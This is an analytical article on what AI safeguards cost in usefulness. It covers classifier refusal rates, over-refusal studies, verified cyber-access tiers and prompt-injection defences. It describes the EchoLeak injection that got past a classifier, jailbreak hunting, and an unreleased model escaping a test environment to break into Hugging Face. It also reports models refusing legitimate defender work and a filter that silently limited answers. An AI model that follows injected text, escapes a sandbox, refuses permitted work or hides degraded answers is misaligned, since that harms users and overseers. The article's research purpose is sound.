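On this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first system and the last. The two intermediate systems refused even less, so the final step raised refusals slightly in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing. The systems guarded different models, and small differences in refusal rates may partly reflect different traffic. The cut in computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% on traffic to its Opus 4 model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

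The evidence for better security is weaker than it looks in the table. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. The team also changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds.

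Paid participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. No such jailbreak has been reported for the final system, possibly only because the right people had not yet tried. All these results come from the developer and cover a narrow set of weapons topics that few honest users ever raise.

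### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Many more people have honest reasons to ask about software flaws or viruses than harmful ones. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that requests were rerouted in under 5% of sessions on average.

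That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers, because it counts sessions instead of single requests. If each session contained 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% rate for sessions would mean a rate of about 0.26% for requests. The session figure also includes fallbacks that Anthropic intended.

Many of the honest requests were blocked on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests it knows are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and in biology it blocked almost all queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that the alternative was to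 delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. That is a reasonable argument for programmers and office workers, who got the model sooner, but biologists got little from the early release.

The filters changed several times after launch. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably adds little protection.

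In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5.1, released in September, has 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The biology figure probably reflects the August improvement, since Fable 5.1's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

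None of these reductions comes with a starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many legitimate requests the filters still block. The system card also defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher's virology question is sent to a weaker model, it doesn't count as a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block dual-use questions. A developer could therefore reduce its false positive rate to zero while such researchers still lose access for legitimate work.

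### Filters that users cannot see

Fable 5 also launched with a filter that limited help with developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that attackers can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden filter can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

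The argument has some merit, because an attacker who gets no sign of a block has trouble learning which wording avoids it. But honest users get no sign either, and may take a deliberately limited answer for the model's best effort. They also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the developer has less evidence of false positives. Within days Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

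### Testing for excessive refusal

Researchers measure excessive refusal with requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. XSTest, a small hand-written benchmark, includes questions such as how to kill a running computer process, along with harmful questions that look similar. OR-Bench contains tens of thousands of prompts generated with language models. The main score is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The harmful prompts are a necessary check, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

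Anthropic runs its own test of this kind, with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and a matching set of harmful ones. The September 2026 system card gives results for each model alone and with the standing instructions Anthropic adds on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | The same, with website instructions | Harmless requests refused, model alone | The same, with website instructions |
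|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the share of harmful requests handled badly fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from zero to about 0.3%. This is worthwhile if harmful requests are common. If they are as rare as in the earlier example (100 in a million), the instructions prevent about 5 bad answers per million requests and cause about 3,400 needless refusals. But the test prompts cover only sensitive subjects, so the refusal rate for ordinary traffic would be lower.

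Anthropic tested Fable 5 on harmless requests without the classifiers that guard it in actual use. The model alone refused only 0.01% of them, but the version customers got in June blocked almost every question about biology. A benchmark of excessive refusal reflects what customers experience only if testers run it on the complete system.

### What a low average hides

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects June 2026 results from outside testers who used the complete system. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to an older model on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

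Vals AI scored the model twice, once accepting the older model's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, because more than a third of the correct answers had come from the older model. The overall index therefore barely reflects the filter's effect on a chemist, who would have found the model unusable for much of her work.

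The arithmetic behind this is simple. The overall rate is the average of each group's rate, weighted by the group's share of traffic:

overall rate = Σ (share of traffic × group's rate)

If biologists send 0.5% of requests and the filter blocks all of them, the overall block rate rises by only half a percentage point. Even the weapons classifiers, with their 0.05% rate, could block biologists often. If all 500 mistakes in a million exchanges fell on 5,000 exchanges with biologists, the filter would block one in ten of those exchanges.

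A low rate of mistaken blocks per step can also add up over a long task. At a rate of 0.05% per step, a software agent that takes 100 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the steps are independent. At 1% per step, the chance is 63%. If a block switches the agent to a weaker model partway through, that model finishes the task, and the user may not notice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

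Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity after the September update. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long tasks and nearly all of its therapeutics tasks.

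Benchmarks of this kind overstate how often an average user is blocked, because they use difficult professional problems, some of which Anthropic intends to block. For professionals in these fields, they are still a better guide than the average over all traffic. Developers could publish separate rates for honest users in each field, and Anthropic has started to measure one such group. It used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of cybersecurity traffic, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

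## Can verified access let security professionals in without letting attackers in?

Verified access gives looser safeguards to users who have proved who they are and what they do. It can open a model to many security professionals whom ordinary filters block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have often refused requests from many defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified-access programmes for cybersecurity. Verified access also makes misuse harder, but an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the same help as its owner.

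### Why the wording of a request is not enough

A security analyst might ask a model how malware restarts itself after a reboot so that she can remove it from an infected computer. Someone writing malware could ask exactly the same question. Both attackers and defenders could also ask for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Defenders run exploits on their own servers to check that a patch works.

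A classifier that sees only the text has to give both senders the same score, however well its developer trained it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows what else could separate them:

odds of an attacker after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | attacker) / *P*(evidence | defender)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write a given request, its wording doesn't change the odds that the sender is an attacker. Evidence from outside the text, such as proof that the sender works for a security firm, can still change those odds.

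In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 people who ask for exploits are attackers, and an identity check passes 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers. The check would admit 8,910 defenders and 5 attackers, so about 1 in 1,800 of those admitted would be an attacker. It would also shut out a tenth of the defenders. If half the attackers could pass, using forged papers or stolen accounts, the share would rise to about 1 in 180.

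### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse people known to be defenders. It analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024.

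The models refused requests in 291 exchanges, or 12.2% of the total. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response, and zero for log analysis.

Campbell (2026) summarizes the study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* and describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the study's figure also includes refusals softened with an explanation and vague answers without usable detail. A program identified all of these by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to", and it counted too many. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. A representative sample would have contained far fewer refusals, so we can't use this check to correct the 12.2%, but the true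 rate is probably lower.

Requests that contained at least one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest (30.5% against 11.2%). The paper calls the two groups equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests, and those with attack words may have been more sensitive in other ways. Attack words also explain only a small share of the refusals. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 requests contained any of them, so about 255 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them.

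Campbell and colleagues tested this by training programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each program by how often it rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that knew only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently refusing requests because they resembled harmful ones in meaning, and that is harder to fix than a list of banned words.

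Claiming to be authorised did not help. Requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) had a refusal rate of 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the refused requests were rewritten without such claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. That drop is limited evidence that the claims caused refusals, because it amounts to roughly 11 refusals among about 130 requests. Some of it may also come from resubmission alone, since models often answer differently when asked again, and the study reports no test in which the refused requests were resubmitted unchanged. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, is based on about ten requests.

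A model has good reason to give little weight to a user's typed claim to be a security professional. An attacker can type the same sentence just as easily, so the claim barely changes the odds that the user is a professional. Campbell proposes that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system, which a user cannot simply write into a prompt.

### A refusal in the middle of an attack

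Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). The switch delayed the response, though the article doesn't say by how long.

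He argues that most organisations would have done worse, because Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and it could switch to one at short notice. He advises measuring how often a model refuses security work and keeping a fallback ready, or using a model that doesn't refuse at all. This is one case, but it shows why an average refusal rate understates the harm. The average counts a refusal that delays a student by a minute the same as one during a break-in, when the attacker keeps working while the defender looks for another tool.

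Refusals are a bigger problem for software agents, which may have nobody at hand to rephrase a request. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the computer it infected. At the study's rates, the agent would get through both steps only about 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562), assuming the two refusals are independent. It might also report the job as finished when it was not.

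### Anthropic's three tiers

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argues for checking people as well as text, because the risk depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. Both companies now sort verified users into tiers and ask for more proof before they remove more safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for people whose work the filters block. People don't need it to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts, which Anthropic considers ordinary use. The program had a single level of access until Anthropic revised it on 6 October 2026.

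| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
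| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. An organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its API keys (passwords that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic accepts no long-lived keys and requires phishing-resistant authentication.

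Red Team Access already requires the stronger authentication, along with background checks, accounts on the company's own domain, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a real security programme, that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and that the testers are qualified. A testing firm can instead show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

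For Specialized Access, an organisation must also list the work that Red Team Access still blocks and show that it has permission to test such systems. It needs single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, isn't enough to qualify, since most operators only defend their systems.

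In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its filters for other subjects, such as biology, stay in place, and it warns that its cyber filters may still block some permitted work. Approval covers only the applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting, so a security firm needs further approval to use the model for clients.

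### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and said in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which at the time gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

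In August, OpenAI introduced two Daybreak access tiers, Blue for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. Red gives access to models specially trained in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a company test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

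| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result because it removes only the separate filters around the model, and the model itself has learned to refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past those refusals. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value to an ordinary defender, since these requests are mostly the kind of work Red is meant for. It also measures only whether the model complies, not whether its answer is correct.

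OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to use Blue. Red is open only to organisations and a few individuals with exceptional access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organisations to pass a business check and to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, needs separate approval, and by default programs can access it only from approved network addresses.

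The two programmes now differ most in what they offer individuals. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use successors of the model that Anthropic once limited to about 40 organisations. By late November 2026, OpenAI offered Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user's organisation had Red access.

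Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's Codex app, a user signed in through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. This reduces risk with little inconvenience, since an approved employee works under the standard safeguards until she needs Daybreak. Approved users may not pass Daybreak on to customers, for whom OpenAI has a separate partner programme.

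### What the checks cost honest users

Applicants must share private information to get access. Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds these images. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images or train models on identity data. OpenAI also uses Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and signals such as the health of the user's device.

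Keeping the images away from Anthropic's systems limits what a breach there could expose, but it moves the risk to Persona. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 Persona files were accessible in an earlier security incident, though their sensitivity is unclear. The article concerns a rule for accounts that Anthropic had flagged for possible violations, which the company called unrelated to the release of its Fable and Mythos models. But the check works the same way. Software turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry and matches it against the document. Users can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent.

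Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme to monitor for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI requires a separate application for zero data retention, under which a provider stores no prompts or answers after processing. Retention is more sensitive than usual in security work because a prompt may contain an unpatched flaw or files from a company that attackers have just broken into.

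A two-day wait is short for planned work but far too long for someone whose systems are under attack, so an organisation has to apply before it needs the access. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

Both companies also reserve their higher tiers for organisations. An independent researcher can confirm a flaw under Defense Access, but she can't apply for the Anthropic tier that covers exploit development, however skilled she is.

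Safeguards block some people who should not need verification. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in his own product and the safeguards then stopped it during the repair. He objected to handing over his ID and data and to waiting for approval, and fixed the flaw with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3. Anthropic describes patching a known issue as ordinary use, so this looks like a false positive that verification would leave the user to resolve.

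Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply, without promising approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports losing Blue this way after having it for more than a month, then failing the new check. We have only the user's side, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that support staff cannot override a verification decision.

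### If attackers can use open models anyway

Criminals can avoid identity checks by downloading an open-weight model and stripping out its safety training, a technique called abliteration. Bianco thinks they mostly don't need to, because models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already have far fewer restrictions than the leading commercial ones. He adds that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own machines after the providers banned them. On this view, identity checks mostly slow down honest people.

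The critics are right about any task that an open model does well enough. Refusing to explain a well-known exploit protects almost nobody, and each wrongful refusal still does just as much harm. But when only a restricted model can do a task, the restriction delays attackers who rely on open models until those models can do it too.

Defenders can use that time to repair software. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI told Google, which issued a fix. Once users install a fix, it protects them whichever model an attacker has. The same model found over 400 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system, and until the developers repair them, anyone with a similar model could find them too.

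It is uncertain how long a restriction would delay attackers. Bianco says that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but a model can reason well in general and still be worse at finding unknown flaws. A developer could test this by giving the blocked tasks to the best open models, then lift the restriction on any task they complete.

### Differential access

The plan to give defenders a head start is called differential access. Its advocates want developers to shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. They complain that developers usually consider the harm a capability could do but not whether important defenders could use it safely. If a developer denies a capability to everyone, defenders have nothing comparable when attackers steal a model that has it, build one or get one from an open release.

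The advocates propose three levels of restriction. For low-risk capabilities, developers should promote access by releasing models openly or paying for defenders to adopt them. For riskier ones, they should manage access by checking who the users are and controlling what each can do. For capabilities on the level of a state's hackers, they should deny access by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. The choice also depends on how well a defender can secure the model and how many other people its work protects. A supplier of widely used software might therefore get access before a small shop, because one repair to its software protects all its customers.

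Both companies' programmes roughly follow this pattern. Everyone can use the ordinary models for secure coding. Defense Access and Blue manage access for a large group, and Specialized Access comes close to denying access by default.

Verified access can fail through stolen credentials, because a thief with an approved account gets a model with weaker safeguards. If each user's account has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others, an organisation with 75 users has a 53% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 25 users has a 22% chance. This is a good reason for Anthropic's limits on user numbers. Replacing access keys every week limits how long a stolen key works. Physical security keys also resist fake login pages, because the key's response works only for the real site.

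Such measures do little against an insider, who has a real identity and a working key. Background checks may catch someone with a criminal record, but not an employee who later takes a bribe. Providers rely mainly on monitoring to guard against insiders, which requires keeping data that security teams would rather not share. Anthropic also accepts an organisation's own attestation that its security controls are in place, so a careless or dishonest applicant could overstate them.

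Verifying a user's identity also doesn't prevent mistakes by the model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards carries added risk from misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as well as from misuse. It urges customers to run such models in isolated environments and to use a separate review step to block destructive actions.

Strict checks also exclude defenders who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A grid operator outside the United States that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government. A testing firm without an accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two certified testers before it can get Red Team Access. A small hospital may have no managed devices and no one to set them up, even though its weak security makes it an easy target.

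Small organisations can benefit without using the model themselves. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved security firm can run the model for a client, who receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The client needs no verification of its own, but it must be able to pay the firm. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised direct access, training and support, to be used over six months. Nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of open-source software can register through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though registering guarantees neither the funding nor access to a model.

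## How much usefulness does an AI agent lose when it is protected from prompt injection?

An agent protected from prompt injection can lose almost none of its usefulness or more than half of it, depending on the defence. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads reduces its usefulness only slightly, but determined attackers still often succeed. Designs that restrict what that text can influence stop nearly every attack in tests, but they also block some legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice that arrives by email. Verifying users doesn't help, because the attacker is whoever wrote the email or web page, not the user.

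### Why agents are exposed

An agent is most at risk when it can read text from strangers, see private data and send information out. Because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in one stream, a hidden sentence in an email can make it look up private files and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack, but an assistant that can't read incoming mail, can't open files or can't send anything is much less useful.

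In 2025, the security firm Aim Security used an attack called EchoLeak to show that this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches a user's email and files to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker only had to send an email. When the user later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such emails, but the researchers got past it by wording theirs as an ordinary request to a human reader.

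Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In that attack, the data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own security software might have recorded nothing.

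According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. This restriction blocks an attacker's email, but Copilot may also miss a supplier's email that the user needs.

### What the tests count

Most comparisons of defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. It also has 629 attacked cases, each of which pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. A program checks the result, for example whether money has moved in the simulated bank. Researchers report three measures:

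- *Benign utility* is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *CapLite* (2026) reports that a defence called DRIFT stopped every attack on four small models, but these models completed fewer than 10% of tasks when under attack. Inaction can be hard to spot even without an added defence. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. The researchers found in the logs that the model often put off financial actions when the request left out details, so they told it to act without asking for clarification.

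The usefulness lost to a defence also has to be measured by comparing the same model with and without it. In 2024, no model completed 66% of the AgentDojo tasks, even without an attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports 89.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A protected agent from 2026 could therefore complete more tasks than an unprotected one from 2024, even if the defence made it much less useful.

### Training a model to ignore embedded instructions

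The simplest defences only change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after each document the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several such defences raised GPT-4o's benign utility, presumably because they drew more attention to the original request. However, in tests with GPT-4.1, *Kairos* (2026) found that prompt-level defences preserved utility but barely reduced attack success.

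Training works better against ordinary attacks. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can compute with. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, add five artificial tokens in front of the input and train only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all. The model's own weights stay fixed. The training looks for the embeddings *t* that give

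min over *t* of E[ −log *p*(*y* | *t*, *x*) ]

Here *x* is a request together with the data it refers to, and *y* is the answer the model gave before anyone tampered with the data. In half the training examples, the researchers insert a foreign instruction into the data but leave *y* unchanged. The embeddings must therefore make the model answer as if the inserted instruction weren't there. Because the target answers come from the model itself, its ordinary style changes little. A developer who doesn't need the protection can leave out the five tokens and get the original model back.

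The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm, a set of written instructions. Answer quality is the share of answers that a judging model chose over GPT-4 Turbo's. Each cell gives the figure without the five tokens, then with them.

| Model | Answer quality | Success of fixed attacks | Success of optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5% → 27.0% | 51.4% → 0.5% | 94.7% → 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% → 28.5% | 69.2% → 0.5% | 96.2% → 24.6% |
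| Falcon3 7B | 30.7% → 29.2% | 84.6% → 4.8% | 94.2% → 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.7% → 34.2% | 93.3% → 1.0% | 95.7% → 73.6% |

Quality rose or fell by at most 1.5 points, and fixed attacks almost stopped working. But when the attacker used the model's weights and the embeddings to search for effective wording, nearly half the attacks succeeded on average. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial model, but anyone can get it to an open-weight one.

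We can't infer much about agents from these figures, because answering a written instruction is much easier than completing a chain of actions. Chen and colleagues also tried the tokens on InjecAgent, a test in which the model uses tools, and the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 5.2%. They measured only attack success on that test, so we don't know whether the models also became worse at using the tools.

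*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) measured utility and attack success on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B raised utility under attack from 24.9% to 31.8% and cut attack success from 4.2% to 0.9%. A second round of training eliminated the remaining successful attacks, but utility fell to 28.2%, a drop small enough to be chance. So training can improve security and usefulness together, at least when the original model is weak. Attacks also succeed less often on a weak model than they would on a better one, because the weak model often fails at the attacker's task too.

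### Detectors

A detector looks for embedded instructions in each email, file or web page the agent retrieves. The version that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 stopped the agent after a single alarm, and false positives significantly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

The newer paper *AutoDojo* reports that a detector called PIGuard cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent lost about 39% of the tasks it could otherwise do. A false positive rate of about 9.5% per document would be enough to cause this loss if each task involved five documents and any false alarm ended the task.

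Without any defence, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded on DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time, and the PIGuard detector lowered this to zero. If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, the detector would prevent at most 0.1 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks and make about 350 legitimate tasks fail. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more damage than about 3,500 failed tasks. That might be true for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, but it is very unlikely for one that books meeting rooms.

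*AutoDojo* generates new attacks aimed at the system under test. These succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the detector, and in 13.2% on banking tasks. Defences that score well against fixed attacks have generally done much worse against adaptive ones.

### Honest applicants and résumé screening

A defence can harm people who never use the system, such as job candidates in the earlier recruiter example, where one candidate hides an instruction in a CV. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested two defences on LinkedIn profiles and job postings. One added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other trained the model further on general conversations with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learned to point out the inserted text.

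| Defence | Honest candidates accepted | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 42.2% |
| Anti-cheating line | 33.7% | 32.1% |
| Extra training | 35.9% | 26.8% |
| Both | 26.8% | 16.0% |

The study reports that the combined defence increased false rejections by 19.4%. This is a change in percentage points, as the share of honest candidates accepted fell from 46.2% to 26.8%. The number of honest candidates accepted therefore fell by about 42%. The study's "utility score" of 80.6% for this combination is 100 minus 19.4, so it makes the loss for suitable applicants look smaller than it was.

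Some of the rejections may have been correct. The study counts a rejection as false if the undefended model had accepted the same honest résumé, and that model could have been too generous. Three people with hiring experience sorted 61 pairs of jobs and candidates into matches and non-matches. All three agreed on only 25 pairs, 19 of which were non-matches.

The anti-cheating line barely affected the most successful attack, hidden text that rewrites the job's requirements, which worked 80.9% of the time without the line and 80.7% with it. The line also lowered the acceptance rate of honest candidates by 12.5 points. Extra training alone did better on both measures.

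### How CaMeL pays an invoice

Some designs limit what any outside text can influence, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. In a simple version, the model chooses its tools before it reads anything untrusted, so an agent asked to summarise emails would have no tool for sending them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of their attacked cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay an invoice needs a payment tool, which an attacker could use to steal money.

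CaMeL, a design published in 2025, goes further by using two models. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe a privileged model that plans the work but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model that reads outside text but can't act. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Acme. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, along these lines:

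```
email = find_latest_email(sender="Acme")
bill = read_with_quarantined_model(email, ["account", "amount"])
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, labels it untrusted, and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount. Both values keep the untrusted label because they came from the email. Before the interpreter sends any money, it checks the labels against a security policy, which might require the recipient's account to come from a trusted source.

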